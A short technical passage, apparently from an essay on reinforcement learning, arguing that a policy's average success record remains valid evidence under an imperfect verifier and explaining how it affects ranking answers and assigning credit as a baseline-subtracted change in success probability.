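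A policy's average record is valid evidence about the probability that a single answer will succeed. It remains valid evidence after the answer exists, as long as the verifier is imperfect. How useful it is depends on choosing a suitable reference class and on the policy not having changed since the record was compiled.

Comparing answers requires only their order. The record can't change the order of two answers by the same policy to the same query, as in the earlier table of decisions, but it can reverse the order of answers from different policies. For example, a failing answer from the 98% policy, at 0.84, ranks above a passing answer from the weak policy, at 0.69. That order is right for a user who wants the answer most likely to be correct, but wrong for a judge in a contest between solutions, who should rank an answer that passed the check above one that failed.

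Credit for an attempt, by contrast, is the change in the probability of success. When the verifier passes an answer, that probability rises by 0.49 for the weak policy and by 0.17 for the strong one. The strong policy's answer is more likely to be right but gets less credit, because its probability of success was already 0.80 before it wrote anything and rose only to 0.97.

Leaving the record out altogether would also be a mistake, because calculating an attempt's credit means subtracting an accurate baseline from its result. The admissibility rule for critics requires only that the record exclude the attempt's own result.
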